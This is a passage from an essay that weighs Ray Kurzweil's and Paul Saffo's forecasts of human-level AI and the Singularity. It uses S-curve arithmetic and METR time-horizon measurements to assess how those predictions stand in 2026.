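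AI Impacts also questions why a billionfold advantage should mark the Singularity. In Kurzweil's scenario, factories in the early 2030s already add as much brainpower each year as the whole human race has, and it is unclear why that would be less disruptive. His argument about software is even looser, because he gave reasons to think that knowledge of the brain was growing quickly but did not show that it would be sufficient by 2029.

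The AP story, which Fox News ran as *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans*, understandably confused the two dates. The reporter described the Singularity as the point where machines become smarter than their makers, and Kurzweil expected machines to reach the human level in 2029. But Kurzweil used "Singularity" for a later and larger change, in which people merge with the machines.

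Kurzweil had once given a less exact date. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) recalled that his book from the 1980s predicted machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050, and said that his view had basically not changed.

### What Saffo's rules suggest about AI

Saffo's general forecasting rules suggest how he would have handled the question, though applying them to AI in 2007 is an inference. Long Now's *Six Rules for Effective Forecasting* lists the rules from his July 2007 Harvard Business Review article, which begin with defining a "cone of uncertainty" and end with knowing when not to make a forecast. In *Embracing Uncertainty*, a talk four months after the Summit, Saffo (2008) explained that the cone widens because the next decade holds more surprises than the next week. He thought a forecaster should map the edges of what might happen instead of predicting an outcome.

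The Summit speakers' predictions formed a wide cone of uncertainty. According to Bailey, Peter Voss was almost certain that AIs would arrive within ten years, and thought five quite likely. Hughes thought that greater-than-human machine minds were very likely within fifty years. Their answers range from 2012 to 2057, and some people doubted that a Singularity would come at all. A forecaster who followed Saffo's first rule would have reported that range and tried to explain it. Kurzweil's older prediction of 2020 to 2050 is closer to this approach than a single year would be.

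Another of Saffo's rules is to look for the S-curve. SKMurphy's *Another Perspective on Paul Saffo’s Forecasting Talk Aug 28* (2007), a second account of the breakfast talk shortly before the Summit, reports that he described change as slow and quiet at first, then suddenly exploding and tapering off. His example was the Internet, which was almost 20 years old in 1988, when it began the climb that led to the dot-com boom. He said that someone who has found the flat start of such a curve is always safer betting that events will unfold slowly. The first account of the breakfast, also by SKMurphy, adds that technologists usually underestimate how long a technology will take to succeed, lose heart just before it does, and then underestimate how widely it will spread.

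Saffo's rule is a useful warning against impatience, but it is hard to use it to date AI or to decide between 2029 and 2057. Researchers had been working on AI since the 1950s, so by 2007 the field was already far past his usual 20 years. That could mean the take-off was overdue, or that the technology that mattered had not yet been invented and the 20 years had not begun.

Saffo gave a related warning in November 2008 at Convergence 08, a conference in Mountain View, California. According to Cannon's notes, *Convergence 08 Paul Saffo Keynote* (2008), he said that people looking to the future tend to compress the exciting things together, whereas history has long dull stretches. In 2005, McGee had heard him give a shorter version, "Never mistake a clear view for a short distance."

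Some of Kurzweil's nearer dates fit that description. In July 2007 he predicted that computers would "disappear" into clothes and common objects in 2010 (Cannon, 2007, *TransVision Thursday Keynote Ray Kurzweil*), but people were still carrying laptops and phones that year.

In his January 2008 talk, Saffo said that a technology had shaped each recent decade. He said microprocessors had led to the personal computer in the 1980s and lasers to the World Wide Web in the 1990s, and cheap sensors were leading to a "robot takeoff" in the 2000s. His evidence included a race for robot cars in the Mojave Desert. No car finished in 2004, but five of 23 did in 2005.

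This is the closest the surviving accounts of his talks from that period come to giving a date for AI, and it concerns robots, not human-level minds. The forecast was also too early. Greg Sherwin, an engineer writing in Imagining the Digital Future's *Heart & Soul*, describes how a power cut in December 2025 disrupted so many driverless Waymo cars that San Francisco's traffic seized up. That was 20 years after the successful race, so the timing of robot cars fit Saffo's general rule better than his specific forecast.

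According to Saffo, even stories take years to have an effect. He said in the same talk that science fiction plants "idea bombs" in teenagers, who make them real 15 years later. The accounts of his 2007 case for hopeful stories don't include this mechanism.

### Can anyone tell the curves apart?

An invented example shows why an S-curve makes dates hard to predict. Two technologies start at 1 and at first grow almost equally fast. One doubles every year without limit, reaching 2ᵗ after t years. The other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, given by 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ).

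**Illustration: growth with and without a ceiling**

| Years | Doubling every year | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two technologies' scores differ by about 3 per cent, which is small enough for ordinary measurement error to hide. Nobody could tell from those early figures which curve a technology was on, or where the ceiling was. Yet if human-level AI required a score of 10,000, the first technology would reach it in the fourteenth year and the second never would.

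Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argued that as one levels off, another takes over. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, he counted Moore's Law as the fifth technology in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend. Critics often compared exponential growth to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food and space. Kurzweil answered that technology differs because each generation provides better tools for making the next.

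In the example, a successor would have to reach about 33 times the first technology's ceiling by year 15 to keep up with the doubling. Kurzweil could point to four such transitions in a century of computing. They are good evidence about computing power, and Saffo's S-curves do not refute them, since Saffo also expected one technology to follow another. But the technologies in Saffo's sequence did different jobs. Microprocessors computed, lasers carried data and sensors collected information about the world, so there was no single trend to extrapolate.

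Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk in the same Long Now series, said that the fate of individual projects is always unknowable but that the combined result of very many is knowable in surprising detail. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many customers will die in a year without knowing which ones. The disagreement therefore depends on what human-level AI requires. Kurzweil's method can date it if it follows from the sum of progress in computing, but if it depends on a few particular discoveries, it is more like the individual projects whose fate he called unknowable.

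Kurzweil and Saffo both recommended looking back twice as far as you look forward. Kurzweil advised studying the last twenty years to judge the next ten, because change speeds up. Saffo made the ratio his fifth rule, and at Convergence he told people to look for patterns in that period.

### Saffo's later views

In his 2015 Edge essay, Saffo gave an order of events but no years. He cared more about the place of humans than about whether superintelligence would appear. He expected AIs to take on tasks "from firing weapons to formulating policy" long before superintelligence arrived. He also expected people to give digital beings legal standing long before "robust" AI, his term for machines well beyond the narrow programs of the time. He thought that dealing with narrow programs would teach people that intelligence is a continuum and not a threshold. If so, there may be no clear moment to put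 a date on. Kurzweil, by contrast, had bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation.

Ten years later, Saffo (2025) wrote that anticipating the outcome of AI "with any precision is futile", because the most important causes had yet to occur. He wrote that everyone had predicted the horseless carriage but nobody had predicted the traffic jam. He nevertheless predicted that an AI-generated actor would win Best Supporting Actor at the 2035 Academy Awards and that an AI would win Best Actor before 2040. He had warned readers that parts of the list were intentionally misleading, to save space and provoke thought, so it would be a mistake to score these as ordinary forecasts.

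In 2007 Saffo had advised people to bet on slow change, but in 2025 he described AI as advancing with "unprecedented speed" and expected life in 2035 to be unrecognisable. This fits his own S-curve if AI had left the flat early part by then, though he did not explain it that way.

In his 2026 essay for *Heart & Soul*, a collection about human resilience, Saffo told readers to forget the "hypothetical future of AGIs" (artificial general intelligences, or roughly human-level AIs). He was more concerned with the "primitive AIs" already taking over simple everyday tasks. Just as motors took away people's silence and electric light took away their darkness, he expected AI to take away their solitude, because they would find its company too tempting to refuse. That loss does not depend on when superintelligence arrives, so he had good reason to discuss it separately. But "primitive" poorly describes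 the best AI of 2026, which can do far more than simple everyday tasks.

### The Summit's dates in December 2026

Voss's prediction failed. When his ten years ended in September 2017, no machine could do the range of intellectual work that a person can. Later progress gives an idea of how far off he was. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) put the horizon for mostly software tasks at about an hour in March 2025, more than seven years after Voss's deadline.

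Goertzel's nine years ended in 2016. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that in 2006 he had promised a positive Singularity in ten years, and that in 2009 he counted seven years left, which both give the same end date. But he had always made the forecast conditional on people really trying, and he could say that they didn't. Without a measure of how much effort would have counted, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met.

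Kurzweil's laptop prediction is hard to score because Bailey did not report which estimate of the brain's capacity Kurzweil had in mind. Kurzweil's estimates ranged from 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a factor of 200, which amounts to nearly eight years at one doubling a year.

The 2029 prediction is still open and looks much stronger than it did in 2007. METR found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from earlier in 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but a doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, the same rate as in the post. If that rate continued for three more years, the horizon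 would reach about 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work.

The problem in the table is whether it will continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures since the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Human-level AI would have to do those tasks too. Progress would also accelerate on the steep part of an S-curve, as it would on an exponential.

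Kurzweil was less successful in predicting how AI would develop. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design, but the leading models learn largely from enormous amounts of text. He did mention something similar in 2001, when he predicted that computers would read with understanding in the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's literature.

At the 2026 HumanX conference in San Francisco, Worth magazine reported, Kurzweil still expected human-level AI by 2029, and he plans to publish a book called *AGI Is Here!* in January 2029. Worth added that he made the prediction in 1999, and that participants at a Stanford conference called to evaluate it had thought a hundred years more likely. He has moved another prediction back by a decade. In July 2007 he cited models in which, in less than 15 years, life expectancy would be rising by more than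 a year every year. At HumanX he put that point at 2032.

According to the publisher's description of a recent book by Kurzweil, he still expects the Singularity in 2045, with superintelligent AI arriving in the 2030s. But the arithmetic behind 2045 now looks weaker. In 2001 he said that his chart of computing power per dollar curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The chart he showed at HumanX was a straight line, with a 75-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939. That is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half. At that rate, the 30 doublings he needed between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s would take until the 2070s.
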